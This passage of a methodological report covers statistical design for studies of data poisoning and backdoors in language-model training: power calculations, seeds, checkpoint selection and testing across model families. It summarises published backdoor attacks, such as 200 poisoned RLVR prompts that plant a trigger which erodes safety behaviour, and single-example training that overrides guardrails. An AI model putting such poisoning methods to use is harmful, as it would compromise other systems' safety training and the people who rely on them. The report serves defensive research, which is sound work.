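$$\mathrm{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference $\Delta$ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short half the time, because noise is as likely to lower it as to raise it. To succeed 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. Therefore $\Delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\mathrm{SE}$, and solving for $n$ gives

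$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The 80% is called the experiment's power. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. With a between-run SD of 5 points, detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 16 runs per condition, a gap of 3 points takes 44, and a gap of 2 points takes 98.

Verma uses the same formula and SD, and calls the result a "variance budget". He writes in the caption to a table of these figures that a 5-point gain is defensible with three seeds, but the table gives the correct number, which is 16. With three runs per condition, an experiment would detect a true 5-point gap only about one time in six.

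*How Many Random Seeds?* compares two versions of an algorithm. With five seeds each, they differed by 1,382 points of reward (p = 0.10). Given the standard deviations, an experiment of that size would miss a true gap that large 51% of the time. Using ten seeds each would reduce this to 19%, and the actual comparison with ten gave p = 0.0037.

That calculation used the observed gap as if it were the true one. A poisoning study should instead use the smallest gap that would matter in practice. An observed gap from a few runs may be large by luck, and a study planned around it would then have too few runs.

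### When the spread itself is a guess

The formula needs $\sigma$, which usually comes from a small pilot study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that detecting a 6.3-point gap with 90% power takes about 11 runs per recipe, given an SD of 4.4 points. That number is very rough, because the two ends of their 95% interval for the SD give 3 runs and 406 runs. Their conclusion that single runs were unreliable holds either way.

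Small pilots underestimate the SD on average, so researchers who rely on them tend to plan too few runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* gives an example in which an unlucky five-run pilot yields an SD of 0.6 times the true value, and the researcher plans 7 runs instead of 17. The paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs, but few RL studies of language models would have the compute for that. With a smaller pilot, the researcher can plan with an upper limit for the SD instead. For an 80% upper limit, the researcher multiplies the pilot SD by 1.6 after five runs or by 2.1 after three, which increases the number of planned runs by a factor of 2.4 or 4.5.

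For the SD in the formula, Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of a test set, because neither measures how much training runs differ.

He also suggests reducing the SD instead of adding runs, which is sound in principle because the number of runs needed depends on the square of the SD. In his example, a model trained with 4-bit weights had about a third of the SD of its 16-bit counterpart, which cut the required seeds from 56 to about 6 or 7. But if those SDs come from his four-seed comparison of the two formats, a threefold difference could easily be due to chance, and the seeds were probably evaluation seeds anyway. In robustness work, a training setup that a researcher has made unusually stable may also vary less than the one developers use.

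When the two conditions have different SDs, as they often do, the formula uses $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$ in place of $2\sigma^2$. If clean runs have an SD of 2 points and poisoned runs have an SD of 20 (invented figures), nearly all the uncertainty comes from the poisoned runs, so most of the extra runs should be poisoned ones.

### Pairing seeds

A researcher can give each poisoned run a clean partner with the same training seed, so that both start from the same initial values and see the clean data in the same order. The analysis then uses the difference within each pair. If the results of partners have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of pairs needed is

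$$n_{\text{pairs}}\approx 15.7\,(1-\rho)\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With an SD and a gap of 5 points each, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the requirement from 16 runs per condition to 8.

Pairing seems more promising for SFT than for RL. In SFT, both runs in a pair keep learning from mostly the same answers. In RL, once the poison has changed a few early rollouts, the two runs learn from different text, and any similarity between them may soon disappear. Agarwal and colleagues add that fixing a seed doesn't remove all randomness, because some GPU computations vary from one execution to the next. The correlation between paired runs could therefore be close to zero. In that case pairing has no benefit, and in a very small study it widens the confidence interval, because the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 with three pairs, compared with 2.78 for two separate groups of three.

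A paired comparison also needs more than one seed. Running every condition on seed 42 makes the result repeatable, but someone using seed 43 may get a different answer.

### Runs that aren't exact repeats

Runs already planned for a study can sometimes serve as replicates. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept only one of their accuracy effects, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes. It was smaller than the 7.7-point range from changing the seed, but it came from 15 separately trained models rather than one pair. A permutation test, which shuffles the recipe labels to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large, gave p = 0.0008.

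Zheng and colleagues trained separate models on six increasingly strict versions of a reward. A comparable poisoning experiment would train one model at each of six doses. If the poison did nothing, the attack success rates would rise in the same order as the doses only one time in 720, so seeing that order would be good evidence that the dose matters. It wouldn't locate the threshold, because one run per dose can't show how often the attack works at that dose.

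### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "robust"

If three clean runs had ASRs of 2%, 3% and 4% (also invented), Welch's test comparing them with the three poisoned runs from before (5%, 12% and 40%) would give p = 0.27. A paper could truthfully report "no significant difference between clean and poisoned models" even though one poisoned model shows the attacker's behaviour on 40% of prompts.

The test finds no significant difference because the poisoned runs vary so much, and that variation is itself a reason for concern. Agarwal and colleagues warn RL researchers against reading a non-significant result as showing no effect. They recommend reporting the size of an effect with a confidence interval instead of a yes-or-no test.

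An equivalence test works like the non-inferiority test in the previous section, except that the data have to rule out a difference larger than the margin $m$ in either direction. In practice, the 90% interval for the difference has to lie entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. If the true difference is zero, the number of runs needed for 80% power is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.645+1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{m^2}.$$

The 1.645 is the 5% cut-off for a one-sided test. The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the interval can extend past the margin on either side, so each side gets only half of the allowed 20% chance of failure. With an SD of 10 points and a margin of 5 points, this comes to about 69 runs per condition.

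A robustness claim usually needs only the non-inferiority test, because it isn't a problem if poisoned models show less of the attacker's behaviour. With this test, the 1.28 goes back to 0.84 and the requirement falls to 50 runs per condition. Both run counts assume that the poison has no effect. If it actually raises the ASR by 2 points, which is still acceptable under a 5-point margin, only 3 points of the margin remain and the one-sided test needs about 138 runs per condition.

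A study needs far fewer runs when their results agree. With an SD of 2 points, the formula gives three runs per condition, though a study should do a few more because the formula is too optimistic for samples that small. If a defence holds every ASR close to the clean level, fairly few runs can therefore support the claim that it works on average, but a handful of similar results can't rule out an occasional bad run.

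### How averages hide a compromised run

Suppose a defence works in 19 runs out of 20, leaving the ASR at 3%, and fails in the other, where the ASR is 93%. The mean is 7.5%, which is 4.5 points above a clean baseline of 3%. With a margin of 5 points, a large enough equivalence test would correctly show that the mean is within the margin, even though one trained model in 20 still had a working backdoor. If a single compromised model is unacceptable, the study has to put an upper limit on the share of compromised runs. A limit of 5% requires at least 59 runs with no failures, as shown in the table of runs with no failures.

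The interquartile mean hides more. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for comparing algorithms, partly because it needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. Consider five poisoned runs, one of them compromised:

| Invented figures | ASR by run | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence that failed once | 3, 3, 3, 3, 93% | 21% | 3% |
| Defence that never failed | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3% | 3% | 3% |

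Any attack that works in fewer than a quarter of the runs can disappear from the result in this way, however large the study is.

Jordan and colleagues make the same objection about ordinary performance. They used the plain mean because anyone who wants a reliable algorithm needs a measure that includes its worst results. In poisoning, the worst results for the defender are the highest ASRs.

The score distribution, another tool from the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, suits this problem better. It plots, for every possible score, the share of runs that exceeded it. With ASRs, the line for the defence that failed once would be flat at 20% from an ASR of 3% to 93%, and a reader could check any harm threshold without relying on the researcher's choice. With five or ten runs, a list of the individual ASRs gives the same information.

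### Many comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real effect. If a study tries ten attacks and none of them works, it has a 40% chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests are independent. *How Many Random Seeds?* recommends correcting for this, for instance with the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For ten attacks, the threshold becomes 0.5%, and keeping 80% power then takes about 70% more runs per test.

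Another option is to run all ten attacks as a first screen, pick the most promising, and test it again on new training seeds. The second experiment is a single comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. Its ASR will also be more accurate, because the highest ASR in a screen is usually partly due to luck.

If a researcher claims that a defence withstands five attacks only when it passes a non-inferiority test against each of them, no correction for multiple testing is necessary, because a false claim would require a false pass on every attack that actually works. However, requiring all five passes reduces power. If each test has an 80% chance of passing a defence that is robust, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all five is only 33%. To get back to 80% overall, each test needs about 96% power.

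Adding seeds until the result becomes significant is also a form of multiple testing. A researcher who checks after each of five equal batches of runs and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a false-alarm rate of about 14%. Researchers should either fix the number of runs in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

### Picking the best checkpoint

Each checkpoint's score includes some noise, so the highest score tends to be an overestimate. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent error with an SD of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average.

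Verma describes a search agent whose best checkpoint scored 66.7% on one question set and 41.7% on another, with about 36 questions in each. On 500 questions per set, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%. With 36 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points, which is larger than most gaps between neighbouring checkpoints. Results also differed between larger tests. Two evaluations of the agent's best version, each with 500 questions per set, gave overall scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling error would not easily explain that difference, and Verma does not resolve it.

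Picking the checkpoint with the best test score can turn a loss into a gain. For each domain, Wang and colleagues report both the final checkpoint and the one that did best on the held-out test. When Claude Code chose the training data for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the final checkpoint was 2.4 points worse than the starting model in maths and 4.1 points worse in science. The best checkpoint for maths was 1.5 points better than the starting model, and the best for science was 4.9 points better. The researchers say that these separate best results don't represent a single model that could be deployed.

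Whether researchers report the highest score during training or the score at the end can also decide which method looks better. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published results for CURL, an algorithm for Atari games, came from a procedure similar to reporting the highest score, while those for an older algorithm called DER used the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, it scored far higher than CURL's published results.

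A poisoning study has to choose checkpoints by the same rule for poisoned and clean runs, so it should not report the peak attack success rate (ASR) of each poisoned run alongside the final ASR of each clean run. If the rule is to pick the checkpoint with the best benchmark accuracy, the benchmark prompts should be separate from those used to measure the ASR.

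## Testing more than one model family, size and task

Extra training runs on one model make its result more precise, but they can't show how another model would respond to the same poison. Model families differ in their pretraining data, their earlier safety training, and how often the starting model already shows the behaviour the attacker wants. The last difference matters because RL can only reinforce outputs that the model samples. Any of these differences can make a poisoning result hold for only one family.

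### Wrong rewards that helped Qwen

The clearest warning comes from a study that had no attacker in it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models on maths problems with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. They then tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% and improved under every reward:

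| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

Rewarding a model for matching wrong answers is a form of reward poisoning. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or nothing from RLVR with wrong-answer or random rewards, and some got worse. Someone who tested only Qwen2.5-Math-7B would wrongly conclude that RLVR in general withstands this poisoning very well.

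The label "Qwen" is too broad here because results differ among Qwen models. Shao and colleagues report that the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved only with non-random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters took about twice as long as the 7-billion-parameter version to benefit from random, coin-toss rewards.

Their explanation starts with a habit from pretraining. Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, though the model could not run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. (A table in the paper gives 35% for the others, but only 28% is consistent with the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Training on coin-toss rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%, so a reward that carried no information still made a useful habit more common.

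Writing code can help one model and harm another. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its answers without code. When the researchers made every answer begin with a sentence about using Python, accuracy rose by 15.0 points in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell by 21.6 points in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Before a poisoning experiment, it is therefore worth measuring how often the starting model shows the target behaviour and whether that behaviour tends to earn the reward.

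### Why a coin toss can train a model

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far an update can move a token's probability. Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes should cancel. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 5% can rise only to 6%, but a token at 90% is never stopped by the upper limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, the runs no longer improved reliably, and performance rose or fell by chance depending on the seed.

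Other papers disagree about what happens inside the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards make Qwen2.5-Math retrieve answers it memorised in pretraining. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. Another explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes for a random reward to reinforce.

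Mao and colleagues tested that last idea on two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens later. They trained both on the same saved rollouts with the same coin-toss rewards, yet the outcomes differed, so rollout quality can't explain the difference. About 0.1% more training data was enough to change how the model responded, so a poisoning study has to name the checkpoint as well as the family.

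Their eight coin-toss runs from a single checkpoint finished anywhere from 0% to 82%, which is a reason to be cautious about the original contrast between model families too. One run per model under a random reward can't establish that OLMo doesn't benefit.

Some of the contrast may also come from how researchers test the starting models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies reported in RL papers with official or standardised figures, and they list *Spurious Rewards* among the discrepancies. If a test prompt makes a starting model look worse than it is, training appears to help more than it did. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score was very sensitive to the prompt, and that even irrelevant filler text could raise it. If a prompt suits one model family better than another, the resulting gap in scores would look like a difference in robustness.

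Correct rewards with random errors give a cleaner comparison, because there the model does have something to learn. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty graders in RLVR, describe a study that flipped the reward on a share of the questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with no flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In a simple theory of noisy rewards, flipping a share $q$ of them multiplies the speed of learning by

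$$J = 1-2q.$$

That gives 0.2 for the Qwen run and 0.4 for the Llama run, so the theory, which has no term for the model, predicts that Llama should have tolerated the corrupted rewards better. A claim that "RLVR tolerates 30% corrupted rewards" would have been true of one model and badly wrong for the other.

### Training on a single example

One-shot GRPO trains a model repeatedly on a single prompt, which makes it fairly cheap to try on many models. Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, used it on five base models and tested them on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. All five trained on the same example:

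| Base model | BBQ before | BBQ after | Gain | Step reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.9% | 87.8% | 7.9 | 30 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 56.3% | 86.6% | 30.3 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.0% | 96.4% | 82.4 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 96.0% | 89.6 | 125 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.0% | 97.8% | 97.8 | 50 |

The model families differ much more in their gains, which range from 8 to 98 points, than in their final scores, which are within about 11 points of each other. Most of the variation in gains comes from the starting scores, and some of those are doubtful. Mistral started at 0%, but guessing would score well above that on a multiple-choice test, so it was probably failing to give its answers in the required format. Training may have taught it the format as much as anything about bias. In a poisoning study, a starting ASR of 0% could likewise mean that the model refuses, or that it can't produce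 the behaviour in a form the scorer recognises.

The reported step also differs by model. If the researchers chose each step by its score, the final column of results is somewhat inflated, as with any selection of the best checkpoint. The choice of example mattered too. Deng and colleagues tried eight examples on Qwen 2.5, and the one they used for every other family was the weakest, at 87.8% against an average of 91.8%.

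One-shot GRPO can also damage a model's safety training. According to PulseAugur, a site that summarises AI papers, the related paper *It Takes One to Bias Them All*, by Deng, Zhu and colleagues, gives evidence that training on one example can readily override a model's guardrails. Microsoft (2026) tested 15 models and reports that a single, relatively mild prompt made all of them more permissive across many categories of harmful request. In both cases the one example was all the training data, so the results don't measure the effect of a small dose hidden in a large clean dataset. They do show how easily RL can undo safety training, which is one part of an attack.

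Fifteen models is broad evidence by the standards of this field, but they come from five lineages. Three of them were made by DeepSeek, which further trained existing Qwen and Llama models. If those three are counted under the families they came from, six of the 15 are Qwen, four are Ministral, two are Llama, two are Gemma and one is GPT-OSS.

### A backdoor in five models and three tasks

*Backdoors in RLVR* is the most direct test of poisoned prompts in RLVR so far. The attacker adds 200 prompts to the training set to plant a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests. The experiments cover five models from three families and three tasks (maths with 8,000 clean problems, science with 13,000 and coding with 10,000). The 200 prompts make up 2.4% of the maths training set, including the poison, and 1.5% of the science set, so the abstract's "less than 2%" doesn't hold for maths.

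| ASR with trigger present | Maths, clean training | Maths, poisoned training | Increase, maths | Increase, science | Increase, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 60.9 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 51.5 | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 47.5 | 41.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 65.0 | 61.4 | 64.9 |

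The smallest of the 15 increases is 41 points. Variation between runs is very unlikely to produce increases this large in every cell, so the attack claim is well supported for these models. The paper reports one figure per cell and no spread over training seeds, so the smaller differences between cells are much harder to interpret.

It is also unclear where its headline figure comes from. According to the abstract, the trigger "degrades safety performance by an average of 73%". The average ASR after poisoned training is 69.0%, and the average increase over clean training is 54 points. Neither figure matches the 73%, and the paper gives no derivation for it.

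All these rates count an attack as successful if any of eight sampled answers is harmful, so they are higher than the chance that a single answer is harmful. Sampling eight answers also affects comparisons between model families, because it raises the measured rate more for models whose answers vary more between samples.

The Llama results aren't a fair test of whether the attack transfers to other model families. The attackers didn't assume access to the victim model, so they selected their 200 prompts by trying candidates on stand-in models from the Llama 3 series. Llama 3 8B then had the highest attack success rate on every task. Only the Qwen and Mistral results show how well the attack works on families that weren't used to select the prompts.

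The three tasks change the problems that surround the poison but keep the same attacker's goal and harmful test requests, so they add less variety than they seem to. Science had the lowest ASR in all five models, though never by more than about 7 points, so the attack doesn't seem to depend much on the kind of problem. The tasks don't show whether the same route could plant a different behaviour, such as insecure code. According to the paper's limitations section, the method currently works only for this general loss of safety behaviour.

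### Model size

The ASRs of the poisoned Qwen models on maths fall from 74 to 67 to 64% as the models grow. This is only weak evidence that larger models are harder to poison, because three unrelated numbers have a one in three chance of being in either rising or falling order.

The same falling order appears in science (72, 62 and 61%) and coding (75, 64 and 63%). If only training noise separated the models, the figures would rise in all three tasks or fall in all three about one time in 108. That is decent evidence that this 3B model is more vulnerable than this 14B model. But the comparison still covers only three models, however many tasks they are tested on, and they may differ in something other than size.

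The pattern also disappears when the attack success rate (ASR) is measured as an increase over clean training. That increase shows no steady trend with size, and it is smallest for the 7B model on every task because that model's clean ASR is the highest of the three. The final ASR matters to someone deploying the model, but the increase is a better measure of the poison's effect.

Studies of other training stages don't settle how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters with SFT and found that larger ones generally picked up harmful behaviour faster. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, poisoned preference data for 22 models, using two types of attack and eight scenarios. They found that larger models weren't always more resistant, and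 that the effect of size differed between model series. The two studies used different attacks, models and training stages, so their disagreement can't be attributed to a difference between SFT and RL.

A better test of the effect of model size would use at least two model families, with four or more sizes in each. Results from four sizes will consistently rise or fall with size by chance one time in 12, and results from five sizes one time in 60. Several runs at both the smallest and largest sizes would be even more useful, because they allow an estimate of how big the difference is.

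### Count or share of poisoned data

A researcher might also carry over a finding about poison dose from one training stage to another. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on all of them, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Their smaller SFT experiments showed the same pattern, but they did no RL experiments.

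*Backdoors in RLVR* extends the pattern to RL on a much smaller scale. The attack success rate stayed about the same when the researchers varied the amount of clean data and kept the number of poisoned prompts constant. This result is also easy to overgeneralize, because the datasets contain only thousands of prompts and the claim is about a particular attack.

Fu and colleagues instead describe a log-linear relation between the attack's effect and the share of poisoned preference pairs. The two findings needn't conflict. In a dataset of fixed size, the count and the share rise together, so either could be responsible. Separating them takes an experiment that varies both:

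| Invented design | 5,000 clean prompts | 20,000 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 poisoned prompts | about 1% | about 0.25% |
| 200 poisoned prompts | about 4% | about 1% |

The results will differ between the rows if the number of poisoned prompts matters, and the top-left and bottom-right cells will agree if their share of the dataset matters. The researcher also has to decide whether to train for the same number of steps or the same number of passes over the data, because with a fixed number of steps, the model sees each poisoned prompt less often in a larger dataset.

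The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may be constant only within a model family. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* adapted the PoisonBench procedure for two models at a single dose of 10%, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose in both. This shows that the attack affects both models, but testing one dose can't show whether they need the same amount of poison.

### Environments and algorithms in simulated control

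Policies for games and robots are usually trained from scratch, so they have no model families that share pretraining. The equivalent of testing another family is to change the environment or the RL algorithm.

Huang and colleagues did both when they tested earlier attacks on their wheeled robot. TrojDRL inserts triggered observations and alters the rewards during training. SleeperNets waits until an episode is complete before choosing which steps to poison. The attacks had these success rates under PPO and under trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that also limits the size of each update:

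| Attack | ASR with PPO | ASR with TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| The new attack | 83.5% | 76.3% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but TrojDRL did 9 points better with TRPO and the other three did 7 to 11 points worse. The researchers don't report the spread across training seeds, so these shifts could be due to the algorithm or to chance.

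The change of environment seems to have mattered more. Huang and colleagues describe earlier attacks as highly successful in simulation, where the attacker could usually control everything the policy observed. Their attacker could change the camera image but not the robot's distance sensor, and under those conditions SleeperNets had success rates of only 21.3% and 11.9%. That doesn't prove the attack is generally weak, because they were proposing a competing method and may have spent more effort tuning it. But stopping SleeperNets on this robot would be weak evidence that a defence works, since the attack mostly failed without one.

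### Analysing models within families

Runs of the same model tend to resemble each other, and so do models from the same family. Statisticians call such data nested. For run $r$ of model $m$ in family $f$, a simple description of the result is

$$y_{fmr}=\mu+a_f+b_{fm}+e_{fmr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over families, $a_f$ is how far a family departs from it, $b_{fm}$ is how far a model departs from its family, and $e_{fmr}$ is the difference between runs. With $F$ families, $M$ models in each and $R$ runs of each model, the variance of the overall mean is

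$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma_M^2}{FM}+\frac{\sigma^2}{FMR}.$$

More runs reduce only the last term. No number of runs or Qwen models can reduce the first.

A balanced design can be analyzed without special software by averaging the runs of each model, then the models in each family, and treating the family averages as the data. *Backdoors in RLVR* reports increases that average, over models and tasks, 53.6 points for Qwen, 43.7 for Mistral and 63.8 for Llama. Treating all 15 cells as independent gives a mean of 54 points with a 95% interval of ±4, while using the three family averages gives the same mean with an interval of ±25.

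The wider interval still excludes values below 29 points, so the attack remains impressive. But the calculation includes Llama, which the attackers used to select their prompts. With only Qwen and Mistral, the interval is about ±63 points, because the multiplier for two observations is 12.7. Reporting the two families separately is then more informative than estimating an average.

Correlation also reduces how much each extra model adds. If $n$ results in a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

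$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between grader failures on eight rollouts for the same prompt, which makes eight rollouts worth about 1.7 independent ones. They also cite a finding that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for poisoning results within a model family. If it were 0.5, the six Qwen-based models that Microsoft tested would be worth 1.7 independent models, and all 15 would be worth about seven.

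These intervals assume that the families are a random sample from some larger population, which they never are. Researchers leave out closed models and pick open ones that are popular, fit on their GPUs and work with their training software. The families' training data also overlaps, since developers use much of the same web text and sometimes outputs from each other's models. The calculated interval is therefore best treated as a minimum for the uncertainty about an untested family.

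A claim based on three model families is more defensible if it names them and goes no further, as in "The attack worked in Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3." The general claim "Language models are vulnerable" requires an assumption about how the families were sampled. Three families support a general claim of robustness even less well. Even if they were a random sample and the attack failed in all of them, it could still work in up to 63% of families, by the same calculation as for three runs.

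### When breadth is worth more than extra seeds

Suppose a researcher can afford 12 poisoned runs and wants to estimate the average ASR over families. The between-family SD is 10 points, the SD between models in a family is 6 and the between-run SD is 8:

| Invented figures, 12 runs in total | Standard error of the average over families |
|---|---|
| 1 family, 1 model, 12 runs | 11.9 points |
| 3 families, 1 model each, 4 runs per model | 7.1 points |
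| 3 families, 2 models each, 2 runs per model | 6.7 points |
| 6 families, 1 model each, 2 runs per model | 5.3 points |
| 12 families, 1 model each, 1 run per model | 4.1 points |

To test whether a result holds across model families, adding a new family always helps more than adding another seed if both take the same resources. A new family usually takes more because it needs its own tuning, and a badly tuned run may learn neither the task nor the backdoor. A researcher might be able to run six properly tuned families with the resources needed for 12 carelessly tuned ones.

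The last row also has only one run per model, so a researcher can't tell whether a model is vulnerable or the run was unlucky. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 training seeds collapsed because the model learned to exploit its judge. If three families each had a 50% chance of collapse and a researcher ran each once, there would be a 75% chance that the three results were not all the same. The paper would then probably report a difference between families that doesn't exist.

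Two runs per model are enough to start separating differences between models from differences between runs. If the spread between runs is similar across models, two runs of each of six models estimate it as precisely as seven runs of one model. The spread may differ when some models collapse and others don't, so the paper should report the result of each run.

If the claim is about one named model that a company is about to train, results from other families are of little use to the company, and all 12 runs should use that model. In the invented example, those runs would estimate its mean ASR with a standard error of 2.3 points. An attack claim also needs little breadth. A claim that a defence or training method is robust needs the most, since a single vulnerable family refutes it. For such a claim, it is sensible to try one or two runs in each of several dissimilar families, then use the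 remaining runs on the family that looks most vulnerable.

To compare two training methods, researchers should train each model with both methods, take the difference in results for each model, and average those differences within each model family. A study that used SFT only on Llama and GRPO only on Qwen could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model, even with a hundred runs of each.

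Experimenters should choose model families that they have reason to expect will respond differently to poisoning. Testing a base model and its safety-trained version shows what the safety training contributes. Sampling each candidate with the trigger present, before any poisoned training, shows how often it already produces the target behaviour. Two models with very different rates make a more demanding test than two with similar rates. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the starting rates ranged from 9.0% for Llama to 24.6% for Mistral, so the study gives little evidence about a model that almost never produces the behaviour, even in eight tries.

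## How poison acts in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning

How often a model already shows the target behaviour matters far more in RL than in SFT, because RL can't make a behaviour more common until the model has sampled it. SFT raises the probability of the attacker's answer however unlikely the model was to produce it. This difference largely explains when an SFT experiment will poorly predict what happens in RL, although several smaller differences also matter, and they don't all have effects in the same direction.

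### The two update rules

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, derive both updates for a simple model that answers with a single token. The model gives each possible answer $a$ a raw number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $\pi(a)$. Leaving out the features of the prompt, one training step changes the logit of $a$ by

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]-\pi(a)\big)$$

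$$\text{RL:}\quad \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(R(a)-\bar R\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]$ is 1 for the answer in the dataset and 0 for every other answer. $R(a)$ is the score of $a$, and $\bar R$ is the model's average score on the prompt.

Suppose the attacker's answer has probability $p$ and gets a reward of 1, while every other answer gets 0. SFT on that answer raises its logit by $\eta(1-p)$. RL raises it by $\eta\,p(1-p)$ on average, which is $p$ times as much. When $p = 0.0001$, the average increase from RL is ten thousand times smaller than the increase from SFT.

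It doesn't stay that weak, because the push grows as the behaviour becomes more common. Treating training as smooth and allowing only two outcomes, the attacker's and anything else, these rules give the amount of training needed to bring the behaviour to 50%:

| Starting probability | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 13 |
| 1% | 6 | 108 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10,017 |

One unit is one step with $\eta=1$. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer roughly triples the training time for SFT and multiplies it by about 750 for RL. In the last row, RL spends half of its time raising the behaviour's probability from 0.01% to 0.02%.

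Real answers contain many tokens, which widens the gap. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how SFT adds up a separate loss for each token, given the earlier tokens of the supplied answer. If an answer has ten surprising tokens, each with a 10% chance given the ones before it, the model would write all ten about once in ten billion tries. SFT doesn't need the model to produce that answer itself, because it raises the probability of each token separately. Attackers usually want a kind of behaviour rather than an exact wording, so the relevant probability in RL is normally much higher, but it can still be tiny.

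### GRPO with eight rollouts

GRPO replaces the average $\bar R$ with the average over the rollouts in a group, and divides by their standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

This number, the advantage, determines how strongly the update pushes rollout $i$ up or down. If one rollout out of eight scores 1, the mean is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is 0.331. The success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. (With the sample standard deviation, the figures are +2.47 and −0.35.)

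| Rollouts scoring 1, out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The row with three successes is the primes example from the start of the report. In the first and last rows, every score in the group is equal, so the group produces no update. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a correct grader, and that a GRPO variant called DAPO filters them out. A poisoned prompt on which the behaviour never occurs can therefore stay in the dataset for the whole run without changing the model.

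A behaviour with probability $p$ per sample appears at least once in $1-(1-p)^8$ of groups of eight. That is 57% of groups when $p = 0.10$, 7.7% when $p = 0.01$, and 0.08% when $p = 0.0001$.

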